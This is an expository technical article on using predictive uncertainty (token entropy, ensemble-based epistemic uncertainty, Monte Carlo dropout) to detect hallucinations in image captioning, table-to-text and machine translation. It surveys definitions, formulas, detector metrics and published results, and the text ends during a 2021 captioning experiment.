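# Predictive uncertainty as a signal of hallucination in conditional text generation

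## What hallucination and predictive uncertainty are, and why they might go together

Conditional text generation is the automatic writing of text from a given input, called the source, such as a caption for an image, a sentence about a table, or an English version of a German sentence. The text should stay within what the source supports, and content that goes beyond it is a hallucination. Neural models hallucinate in fluent sentences, so a reader without the source is unlikely to notice. But at every step of writing, the model computes a probability for each word that could come next, and recording the spread of those probabilities (its predictive uncertainty) takes little extra computation. If hallucinations tend to occur where the spread is wide, whoever runs the model can use it as a warning signal.

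In image captioning, the typical error is to mention an object that is not in the image. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a competitive system described a woman on her phone as sitting on a bench, although the photograph contains no bench.

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset with over 120,000 training examples, each pairing a Wikipedia table and a few highlighted cells with a one-sentence description. One table covers the 1939 Currie Cup, a South African rugby competition, in which Western Province lost 17–6 to Transvaal. A model wrote that this was the first Currie Cup and that Western Province won it 17–6. The score is right, but the table doesn't support the claims that this was the first Currie Cup or that Western Province won.

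Translation errors can stray much further from the source. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) gave the German for "But be subtle about it" to a system trained on medical text, and it produced a sentence about pharmacokinetic parameters in patients with renal impairment.

All these systems write in the same way. Call the source x and the output y, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₖ. The model breaks the probability of the whole output into one prediction per token:

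$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\prod_{i=2}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each prediction depends on the source and on the text already written, but the formula does not fix how much weight the source gets. Müller and colleagues note that a neural translator is a language model of the target language with a representation of the source attached, and that it has no explicit mechanism to ensure it covers the source sentence. If the representation is unhelpful, the model can base its prediction on the text so far alone.

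The obvious way to turn the probabilities into a sentence is to take the most likely token at each step, but this can miss a more probable sequence. Suppose "A" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "The" has 0.4, while the best continuation of "A" has probability 0.3 and the best continuation of "The" has 0.9. The greedy choice produces a pair with probability 0.15 and misses the pair with probability 0.36. Beam search avoids this by keeping several candidates. At each step it extends every candidate by every token in the vocabulary, scores the results by their total log-probability, and keeps the best B of them. Rohrbach and colleagues used a beam of 5 for most of their captions, and Müller and colleagues used a beam of 10 for translation. Beam search is an approximate search for probable text, with no separate test of whether the source supports that text.

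### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" from early work on neural machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, to current usage, where it often means any fluent statement that is false. The older sense, which judges output against its source, is the useful one for conditional generation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes this sense precise by defining a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

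Maynez and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. One of their articles reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summary that calls his rival Sadiq Khan a former mayor is an intrinsic hallucination, since both the name and the office come from the article. Another summary dates the election to 2016, which is correct but extrinsic, because the article doesn't give the year. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their human evaluation were wrong. They would accept the true ones if they made for a better summary, but note that the field had no consensus on this.

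An answer can also be true of the world but contradict the source. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) write the two criteria as formulas in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They split the output into individual claims and call the reference text R. The faithfulness criterion marks the output as a hallucination if R fails to support at least one claim. The factual-correctness criterion marks it only if R contradicts a claim, or if some specific claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from R is therefore a hallucination under the first criterion but not under the second. They study question answering with short reference answers, where factual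 correctness is the goal, and accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summarisation and other tasks with a source.

This distinction affects how an uncertainty signal is evaluated. A model may well assign high probability to "2016", because the date is true and may have appeared many times in its training text. Its low uncertainty would then count as a missed hallucination under source-relative labels, but as correct under factual labels.

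In translation, hallucinations must also be distinguished from other errors. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) uses the term only for output that is detached from the source sentence. In one example, a German complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm was translated as a remark about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm, near the station. A mistranslated name or date does not count, because it is still a translation of that part of the source, though a wrong one. Omissions do not count either, but translations that get stuck repeating a phrase do.

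This is narrower than the captioning convention, where a single wrong noun is enough, so a detection score from one task does not carry over to the other. Work on large language models later widened the category again. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts any failure to follow the translation instruction as hallucination, including refusals and output in the wrong language. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) notes that the extra text these models generate may be only partly detached from the source, which makes it harder to detect.

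### Entropy and the argument of 2021

The usual measure of spread is entropy. For a next-token distribution p over a vocabulary V, it is

$$H = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. If four tokens each have probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If one of them has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives roughly the number of plausible tokens, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. The maximum entropy for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is about 10.8 nats.

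Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, proposed that this quantity links hallucinations across tasks that researchers had until then studied separately. Their argument begins by fixing one step of generation, with its source and the text so far, and dividing the vocabulary in two. One set holds the tokens that would be acceptable at this point. The other, call it U, holds the tokens that would introduce something the source does not support. If the system picks its next token at random according to p, the probability of hallucinating at this step is the total mass on U:

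$$h = \sum_{v \in U} p(v)$$

The entropy is a sum over tokens, so it divides along the same line:

$$H = -\sum_{v \notin U} p(v)\ln p(v)\; -\sum_{v \in U} p(v)\ln p(v)$$

The first term reflects a choice among suitable words, and the second reflects unsuitable words that have gained some probability. For example, suppose a model is captioning an image of broccoli and carrots and has so far generated "a plate of food with broccoli and". If the next word is "carrots" with probability 0.5, "vegetables" with 0.3, "rice" with 0.15 and "chicken" with 0.05, then h is 0.20. The entropy is 1.14 nats, with 0.71 from the two suitable words and 0.43 from the two unsuitable ones.

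Xiao and Wang observe that a hallucination probability near zero requires a second term near zero. They do not spell out the proof, but it is short. For a given mass h on U, the second term is largest when all N tokens in U share the mass equally, so it can never exceed

$$h \ln\frac{N}{h}$$

This bound goes to zero as h does. Even if U held 50,000 tokens, an h of 1% would limit the second term to 0.15 nats, and an h of 0.1% would limit it to 0.02. A detector might therefore work, because with a vocabulary of that size, a second term above 0.15 nats means the chance of hallucinating at this step is above 1%.

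The converse does not follow, because −p ln p vanishes when p reaches 1 as well as when it reaches 0. The second term is therefore also tiny when the model assigns nearly all the probability to a single unsupported token. Xiao and Wang say that no monotonic relationship can be derived, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that a very confident model can still hallucinate. Maynez and colleagues had similarly remarked a year earlier that text inconsistent with its input would probably still have a reasonable likelihood under the model.

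There are two further gaps between the argument and a working detector. First, computing the second term requires knowing which tokens belong to U, and Xiao and Wang concede that this set is hard to determine automatically. A detector can measure only the total, which also rises when the source allows many good continuations. Second, h describes random sampling, whereas beam search looks for high-scoring sequences, so it may choose a supported word with probability 0.6 every time even though h is 0.4. The argument is best taken as a reason to look for a correlation, which is more or less how Xiao and Wang present it when they write that the observation "prompts" their experiments.

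### The explanations it tried to unite

Before 2021, each task had its own account of why models hallucinate. In captioning, Rohrbach and colleagues blamed misread images and, especially for the models that hallucinated most, over-reliance on language priors, which means writing words that usually go together regardless of what the image shows. In data-to-text generation, *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2019) pointed to training pairs in which the text corresponds only loosely to the data. In translation, Müller and colleagues pointed to domain shift, in which the system is given a kind of text that was not in its training data.

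Xiao and Wang saw predictive uncertainty as the common theme. This is most plausible for domain shift, where the model has little relevant training data. In a manual check, Müller and colleagues found hallucinations in 2% of translations from the training domain and in 35% on average from other domains. Only one annotator judged the translations, with 100 sentences per domain, but *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports a similar gap, 1–2% against 33–35%. Xiao and Wang add that domain shift and mismatched data are both known to raise the part of predictive uncertainty that comes from doubt about the model's weights.

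However, mismatched training data cannot fully explain hallucination in text generated from tables. Parikh and colleagues had annotators remove unsupported phrases from the training sentences, but human judges still found only 76% of outputs from one of the two best models faithful, compared with 94% of the human-revised references.

Language priors fit the link between hallucination and uncertainty least well. A strong prior can concentrate probability as easily as spread it. If "fork" nearly always follows "broccoli and a" in the training captions, a model that relies on that pattern will write "fork" with low entropy. Reliance on language priors has persisted since the captioning systems of 2018. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, describe 5,000 photographs and found that the words for absent objects depended significantly less on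 the image than the words for objects that were present. The experiment measured dependence on the image, not entropy, so it doesn't show whether the model was also uncertain about those words. Still, the result is a reason to expect predictive uncertainty to miss some hallucinations.

### Scoring a detector

How many hallucinations predictive uncertainty misses has to be measured empirically. Two common measures both use a suspicion score for each output, such as its average entropy, and a human label for whether the output contains a hallucination.

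AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two hallucinated captions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated caption has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on how common hallucinations are.

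That last property can make a detector look better than it is when hallucinations are rare, as they are in translation. Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier in-domain rates of 0.2% to 2%. Precision at a fixed recall makes the problem visible. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector catches, and precision is the share of the outputs it flags that are hallucinations. To measure precision at 90% recall, one sets the threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations and calculates the precision there. Suppose 10 of 1,000 translations are hallucinations. If the detector has to flag 45 translations to catch 9 of the 10, its precision at 90% recall is 20%, and someone has to check 36 sound translations unnecessarily. The same detector has an AUROC of at least 0.86, because the 9 hallucinations it caught all rank above the 954 sound translations it did not flag.

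## How to compute uncertainty at each decoding step

A suspicion score can simply be the entropy of one model's next-token distribution, but entropy alone does not show why the probability is spread out. Several words may fit equally well, as "carrots" and "vegetables" did in the broccoli caption. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the task itself and cannot be removed with more training data. Or the model may have had too little relevant training data to favor one word. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the model's weights, and it should shrink with more data. The two can't be separated using a single set of weights, so the usual method compares several models.

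### Splitting the entropy

Xiao and Wang use an ensemble of M models and carry out five steps for each token:

1. Give every model the same source and the same text so far, and record each model's next-token distribution.
2. Average the M distributions, token by token.
3. Take the entropy of the average. This is the total uncertainty.
4. Take the entropy of each model's own distribution, and average those M numbers. This is the aleatoric part.
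5. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total. The remainder is the epistemic part.

Writing H(p) for the entropy of a distribution p, and p₁ to p_M for the models' predictions:

$$\bar p(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(v), \qquad u_{\text{total}} = H(\bar p)$$

$$u_{\text{al}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad u_{\text{ep}} = u_{\text{total}} - u_{\text{al}}$$

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the reasoning for step 4. Fixing the weights removes uncertainty about them, so the remaining entropy is aleatoric. Because the correct weights are unknown, the method averages this entropy over several candidate sets of weights.

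Xiao and Wang illustrate the two extremes with three models and a vocabulary of three tokens. In the first, every model gives every token a probability of 1/3. The average distribution is then also uniform, so the total uncertainty is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Because the models' predictions are identical, each model's own entropy is also 1.10 nats, and the epistemic part is 0.

Now suppose each model gives 0.98 to one token and 0.01 to each of the others, but each favours a different token. A single model's entropy is only

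$$-0.98\ln 0.98 - 2 \times 0.01\ln 0.01 = 0.11$$

Each token's average probability is (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3, or 1/3, so the total uncertainty is again 1.10 nats. Subtracting the aleatoric uncertainty leaves 0.99 nats of epistemic uncertainty. A detector that used only the total could not distinguish these two cases.

If all three models give 0.98 to the same token, total and aleatoric uncertainty are both 0.11, and epistemic uncertainty is 0. If that token names a fork that is not in the photograph, none of the three numbers indicates the error, because an ensemble can expose a confident error only if some of its members do not share it.

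The epistemic part has a second form, which makes its behaviour easier to see:

$$u_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{v} p_m(v)\ln\frac{p_m(v)}{\bar p(v)}$$

The epistemic part is the average divergence of the models' predictions from their mean, and it equals the mutual information between the next token and the choice of model. It is never negative, is zero only when all the models make the same prediction, and cannot exceed ln M for M models. Its maximum is therefore 1.61 nats with five models and 2.30 with ten, while total uncertainty over 50,000 tokens can reach 10.8. A threshold chosen for total uncertainty won't work for the epistemic part, and one chosen with five models may not suit ten. These properties hold only if step 2 averages probabilities. Averaging the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities can make the epistemic part negative.

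The models also need to share a vocabulary and condition on the same prefix. To check a finished text, one feeds it to every model and records the predictions at each position. To write a new text, the ensemble picks each token from the averaged distribution, and every model adds that token to its prefix before predicting the next one.

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, also tried weighting each model by the probability it had given to the text so far. This is more consistent in theory, because it assumes that a single unknown model generated the whole output, but the weights soon become very unequal. If one of two models gives each token in a ten-token prefix a probability of 0.6 and the other gives each 0.5, the first model already has 86% of the weight. In their English–German experiments, equal weights gave slightly better translations,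 with a BLEU score (word overlap with a reference translation) of 30.1 against 29.9, and more robust uncertainty estimates, especially for mutual information.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a set of models with the same architecture, each trained from scratch with a different random seed. The seed changes the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. Xiao and Wang trained five models for each captioning architecture, and Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models per language pair and six speech-recognition models.

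Training takes most of the extra compute. Malinin and Gales report that training for speech recognition took eight days on eight V100 GPUs, high-end chips at the time. Generation also takes more compute, because every model must make a prediction for every candidate. With five models and a beam of 5, each step needs 25 predictions instead of 5.

The number of ensemble members has no firm rule. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, observe that computational demands usually keep it between five and ten. They warn that such a small sample misses some of the models consistent with the data, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular. Malinin and Gales found that four to six translation models gave most of the benefit of ten. But they measured translation quality and the likelihood of reference translations, so this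 doesn't show that five models are enough to measure disagreement.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids the repeated training. Dropout switches off random units at each training step to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on during generation, runs the same model N times, and treats the N predictions as if they came from N models. The five steps then apply unchanged.

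In *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) switched off 30% of units, the same share as in training. They ran 30 passes per sentence, although using more than ten brought very little improvement. If the translation already exists, each pass only has to score it again, which takes much less computation than translating again.

Neither method suits someone who has a large pretrained model and cannot retrain it. The usual substitute is to sample several outputs and compare them.

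### Scores from a single model

With one model and one pass, there are two basic scores for a token. One is the entropy of the distribution at that position. The other is the negative log-probability of the token that the model actually wrote:

$$s_i = -\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here y with the subscript "<i" is the text before token i. In the broccoli caption, the entropy after "broccoli and" is 1.14 nats whichever word comes next. The negative log-probability is 0.69 if the word is "carrots" and 3.00 if it is "chicken". According to Malinin and Gales, entropy relates to the chance of an error at this position, and log-probability to the chance that this particular token is an error.

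They compared log-probability and entropy on speech recognition, where it is clear which words are wrong. Averaged over the ensemble, log-probability was slightly better. Its area under the precision–recall curve was 36.3% against 34.7% for entropy on clean recordings, and 74.6% against 71.7% on recordings of meetings. A random score would get 3.8% and 41.2%, the shares of wrong tokens. They did not run this test on translation, because a valid synonym or a change in word order would count as an error. Log-probability has the same problem, since it is also low for a correct but unusual word.

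### From token scores to a sentence score

To flag a whole caption or translation, the token scores have to become one number. For an output of k tokens, the simplest options are the sum, the mean and the maximum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i, \qquad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i, \qquad \max_i s_i$$

The same three can be applied to entropies or to epistemic uncertainties. For log-probabilities, the sum is exactly −ln p(y | x), the negative log-probability of the entire output. The mean with its sign reversed is the length-normalised sequence log-probability, usually called sequence log-probability for short:

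$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The choice of sum, mean or maximum can change which output looks worse. Suppose a correct 20-token sentence has a score of 0.3 at every token, while a ten-token sentence has 0.1 at nine tokens and 2.5 at the tenth, where the model has invented an object. The sums are 6.0 and 3.4, so the correct sentence looks worse. The means, 0.30 and 0.34, barely differ. Only the maximum, 0.3 against 2.5, is clearly higher for the sentence with the invented object, and it occurs at that object's token.

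Malinin and Gales measured how much length normalisation improves uncertainty-based ranking. They ranked translations by uncertainty, replaced the most uncertain ones with reference translations, and recorded how quickly average quality rose. They reported this as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for an uninformative ranking and 100 for a perfect one. For English–German, the total uncertainty of the output scored 31 without normalisation and 47 with it.

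The mean token log-probability can hide a few bad tokens among many easy ones. Fomicheva and colleagues show two translations from Estonian that human judges rated 62 and 1 out of 100, although their sequence log-probabilities were almost identical, at −0.50 and −0.48. In the bad translation, the model was nearly certain of the common function words and very unsure of the words that carried the meaning. They therefore also tried the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities, which rises when confidence varies between tokens. They did not try the maximum token uncertainty, which addresses the problem more directly, but a longer text has more chances to contain one unlikely but harmless word that raises it.

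Averages also work poorly for more recent models. *HD-NDEs* (2025) tested six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on true statements and minimally altered false ones, such as a claim that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. Mean entropy had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. The statements had no source text, so this tested factual correctness rather than faithfulness, but it shows that changing one word may barely affect the average.

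### How the scores compare on translation quality

Fomicheva and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these scores. They translated Wikipedia sentences for six language pairs, with training sets ranging from about 560,000 to 24 million sentence pairs. Professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 100. The table shows how each score correlates with those ratings on 1,000 test sentences per language pair, with signs set so that higher is better.

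| Score | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.457 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.613 | 0.147 | 0.251 |
| Standard deviation of token log-probabilities | 0.418 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.595 | 0.264 | 0.301 |
| Sequence log-probability, averaged over dropout passes | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
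| Variance of sequence log-probability over dropout passes | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| Similarity of translations produced with dropout | 0.513 | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.669 | 0.172 | 0.313 |

Averaging the log-probability over dropout passes worked better than using a single pass for every language pair. Entropy did better than the single-pass log-probability only for Sinhala and Nepali, the two languages with the least training data. The variance, the purest measure of disagreement in the table, did much worse than the average. Fomicheva and colleagues explain that it doesn't take into account the probability the model assigned to the translation. The figures for English–German are low because nearly all of those translations were good, which left few bad ones for any score to detect.

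The score in the last row compares the wording of new translations of a sentence made with dropout on. One Estonian sentence says that people fish Nile perch and kapenta from Lake Tanganyika. The system's translation instead mentioned a silver thread and a candle from "Tanzeri". With dropout on, one version mentioned a silver bullet and another a chicken's gavel. For a different sentence that the system translated well, the dropout versions were almost the same. This score takes more computation because the system has to generate new translations to compare. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021) later used several of these dropout scores as inputs to a system that estimates translation quality.

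Fomicheva and colleagues also compared dropout with a real ensemble of four models, on 400 Estonian sentences. The correlation was 0.482 for the single model, 0.526 for dropout and 0.538 for the ensemble. With 400 sentences, a correlation of about 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between dropout and the ensemble is too small to rank them. The ensemble produced better translations, though, with an average rating of 61.2 against 58.9.

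Two smaller experiments suggest weaknesses in relying on a single pass. The researchers first compared Estonian text from the training domain with Wikipedia sentences chosen to be as unlike it as possible. The average sequence log-probability hardly changed, from −0.440 to −0.445, while with dropout it fell significantly, from −0.592 to −0.685. Since hallucinations are far more common outside the training domain, a score that hardly changes between domains is a poor warning. The researchers then trained a system for 60 epochs (passes through the training data). Translation quality levelled off, but its correlation with the model's probabilities kept getting weaker, so choosing the final checkpoint by output quality alone may produce a worse detector.

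These results concern general translation quality, which can be lowered by clumsy grammar as well as invented content, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### Uncertainty over whole outputs

Adding up the token entropies along one output does not give the model's uncertainty about the output as a whole. That would be the entropy over every text the model could write:

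$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\ln p(y \mid x)$$

Malinin and Gales used a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹² different sequences of twenty tokens. The chain rule of entropy breaks the sum into steps, but does not make it tractable:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<i}}\big[H(Y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\big]$$

The expectation is over every prefix the model might have written, but a finished output supplies only one prefix per step. This matters for hallucination because, as Malinin and Gales point out, token scores depend more on the source at the start of a sequence and more on the preceding text towards the end. If a caption has already said that a woman is on a bench that isn't in the image, the words that follow may be easy to predict and so have low entropy.

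One can estimate the full entropy by sampling outputs. For each sample, one computes either the mean negative log-probability or the mean token entropy, and then averages over the samples. Both converge on the length-normalised entropy as the number of samples grows. Good samples are expensive, though, so Malinin and Gales reuse the B candidates that beam search has already found. They weight candidate b by

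$$\pi_b = \frac{p(y^{(b)} \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} p(y^{(j)} \mid x)^{1/T}}$$

where a larger temperature T gives more weight to the less probable candidates.

Disagreement over whole outputs is harder still. An exact estimate of mutual information needs separate samples from every model in the ensemble. Malinin and Gales therefore propose reverse mutual information, which for a single output comes to

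$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\bar p(y \mid x)}{p_m(y \mid x)}$$

Ensemble decoding already produces all the numbers in this formula. The score is high when some models assign the output a much lower probability than the ensemble does. The score is 1.98 nats in the three-token example with three conflicting models, compared with 0.99 nats for ordinary mutual information.

They used ten English–German models to test whether each of these measures was higher for unfamiliar sentences than for ordinary English news. The table gives the AUROC of each measure, computed from five candidates from the beam.

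| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of read-aloud English books | 0.741 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| English news with the tokens shuffled | 0.827 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| French news | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |
| German news | 0.349 | 0.761 | 0.892 |

The AUROC of total uncertainty fell far below 0.5 for French and German because the models copied the foreign words into the output with high confidence. The individual models disagreed more about this copying than about ordinary translations, so the epistemic measures still worked, though not in every case. When English–French models received German, mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.39, while reverse mutual information reached 0.68.

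The ranking was different when the task was to find bad translations of ordinary news. The normalised log-probability of the output under the ensemble did best, with a prediction rejection ratio of 46 for English–German, compared with 28 for total entropy, 27 for mutual information and 29 for reverse mutual information. Malinin and Gales attribute the weakness of entropy to its use of the probability on words the model did not generate, which carries little information about the words it did generate. They measured quality with sentence-level BLEU, so a good translation worded differently from the reference counted as bad, which probably lowered all these figures.

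Computing uncertainty over the whole beam instead of only the best candidate generally helped to detect unfamiliar input. For finding bad translations, it either made no difference or made results worse, because the score also reflected candidates other than the translation being judged. Detecting hallucinations resembles both tasks, since a hallucination is an error in one particular output but is most common on unfamiliar input. Results from either task are therefore not enough to determine which score detects hallucinations best.

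### The dispute over the subtraction

The division into aleatoric and epistemic parts is standard practice. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) calls it arguably the most common entropy-based approach. Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra but deny that the two parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Wimmer and colleagues object that the aleatoric part depends on how much the models have learned. If each token in the three-token example is actually right a third of the time, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1.10 nats. But if three badly trained models are each nearly certain of a different token, the formula puts it at 0.11 nats and assigns the rest of the total uncertainty to the epistemic part. They stress that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, and that one can't tell how far off it is without knowing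 that value.

They also object that the epistemic part is not highest when the learner knows least. Imagine a coin of unknown bias. One learner considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, the usual way to represent complete ignorance. This learner's total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, of which only 0.19 is epistemic. A second learner is sure that the coin always lands on the same side but doesn't know which. The total is again 0.69 nats, but all of it is epistemic, although this learner knows much more about the coin.

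Wimmer and colleagues find it odd that the total uncertainty is the same for both learners, but they grant that one could defend this because both are equally unsure about the next toss. This defence is stronger for a hallucination detector than for a theory of knowledge, because the detector only has to predict whether the next token is wrong, not measure how much the model has learned.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by experiment. It proposes an error measure for whether each estimate corresponds to its own kind of uncertainty, and finds that neither the entropy method nor a common alternative separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It gives the example of a model trained with strict regularisation (constraints that keep its weights from fitting the data too closely), which might show aleatoric uncertainty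 where it should show epistemic.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) comes closest to a reply. It used several human labels per image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to obtain a reference value for aleatoric uncertainty. This value correlated with the models' epistemic uncertainty, so some overlap is unavoidable, and perfectly independent estimates would also be wrong. But the correlation was considerably lower than the one between the usual estimates. The paper concludes that separation by formula is feasible, which suggests that much of the overlap comes from poor estimates and could be reduced. This is only a partial defence of the subtraction, since the test used a related formula, the Bregman decomposition, and concerned image classification, where the possible answers are fixed in advance.

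The critics' argument about what the parts mean is stronger, so it is safest to read the epistemic part as a measure of disagreement among these particular models. Whether that disagreement is useful can be tested separately on labelled outputs. The epistemic part did detect French input that total uncertainty missed. But if regularisation can move uncertainty between the two parts, a threshold on either one needs rechecking whenever the models are retrained.

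## Testing the signal on image captions

Captioning is the easiest task for testing an uncertainty score because a program can label many of the errors. MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, includes a list of the objects in each image and several human-written captions. If a model mentions an object that is in neither the list nor those captions, the object is probably hallucinated.

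### Labelling hallucinated objects

Rohrbach and colleagues turned this idea into a metric called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It covers the 80 types of object that MSCOCO's annotators outlined in the photographs, and it works in four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and make plurals singular.
2. Use a list of synonyms to map each word to one of the 80 types, so that "player" becomes "person". Two-word names need care, since a hot dog is not a dog.
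3. Collect the types that are in the image, both from the outlined objects and from the human captions, which go through the same two steps.
4. Count every type in the model's caption that is missing from that collection as hallucinated.

The main score, CHAIRi, is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

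The caption about the woman on her phone mentions a person, a phone and a bench. Only the bench is missing from the photograph, so the caption's CHAIRi is 1/3. A second score, CHAIRs, is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object.

The synonyms prevent false alarms. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) gives the example of an image whose human caption mentions only a puppy. Without the mapping, a model that wrote "dog" would be marked wrong. Step 3 uses two sources for a similar reason. MSCOCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, which people also call tables, and people writing captions leave out many objects in plain view. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone overstated hallucination rates.

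CHAIR ignores objects outside the 80 types and can't detect errors in colours, numbers, actions or spatial relations. *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) tested it on long image descriptions into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. CHAIR flagged 8% of the hallucinated object words, and only 3% of the words it flagged were hallucinated objects. Much of the shortfall probably comes from objects outside the 80 types. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still applies CHAIR to descriptions of up to 512 tokens, whereas captions in 2018 averaged nine words. Longer descriptions can include more of the details that CHAIR ignores.

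CHAIR's labelling mistakes also affect tests of uncertainty. If CHAIR marks a real object as hallucinated, a detector that correctly gave that word low uncertainty is counted as wrong. Label errors unrelated to the uncertainty score move its AUROC towards 0.5.

### The experiment of 2021

Xiao and Wang tested entropy on four captioning architectures. The FC model receives a summary of the image once, before it generates the first word. Att2In uses attention, which weights some parts of the image more than others at each word. BUTD applies attention to detected objects and other salient regions. These three generate captions with a recurrent network, while the fourth model is a Transformer. Xiao and Wang trained all four on MSCOCO for 30 epochs and tested them on the Karpathy test split, a standard set of held-out images.

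For each object word, they recorded the entropy of the model's prediction at that position and used CHAIR's synonym method to decide whether the object was hallucinated. They then sorted the words into bins by entropy and calculated the share of words in each bin that were hallucinated. The share rose with entropy for all four architectures. They published these results only as a graph. At high entropy the Transformer had the highest share of hallucinated objects, although it had the lowest share overall.

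CHAIR can't evaluate verbs, so Xiao and Wang extracted verbs such as "holding" and "eating" and labelled about 400 per model by hand as suitable or unsuitable for the image. The table shows the percentage of unsuitable verbs in each entropy bin.

| Entropy | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.99 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
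| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.27 | 3.39 | 1.92 | 6.58 |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.86 | 6.58 | 12.77 | 8.82 |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 15.71 | 12.07 | 17.24 | 12.00 |
| Above 4.0 | 31.03 | 22.03 | 25.53 | 43.75 |

If these entropies are in nats, 0.8 corresponds to about two plausible tokens and 4.0 to about 55.

A few examples from BUTD, which Xiao and Wang admit they picked for effect, suggest that entropy rises when an image is hard to interpret, even if the model chooses the right word. The word "cake" had an entropy of 0.09 in a caption of a couple cutting their wedding cake. It had 5.29 in a caption of a woman holding a cup, where the model had apparently mistaken candles in the background for cakes. The entropy of "motorcycle" was also high, at 4.80, in a caption of a motorcycle covered in vines, although the word was correct.

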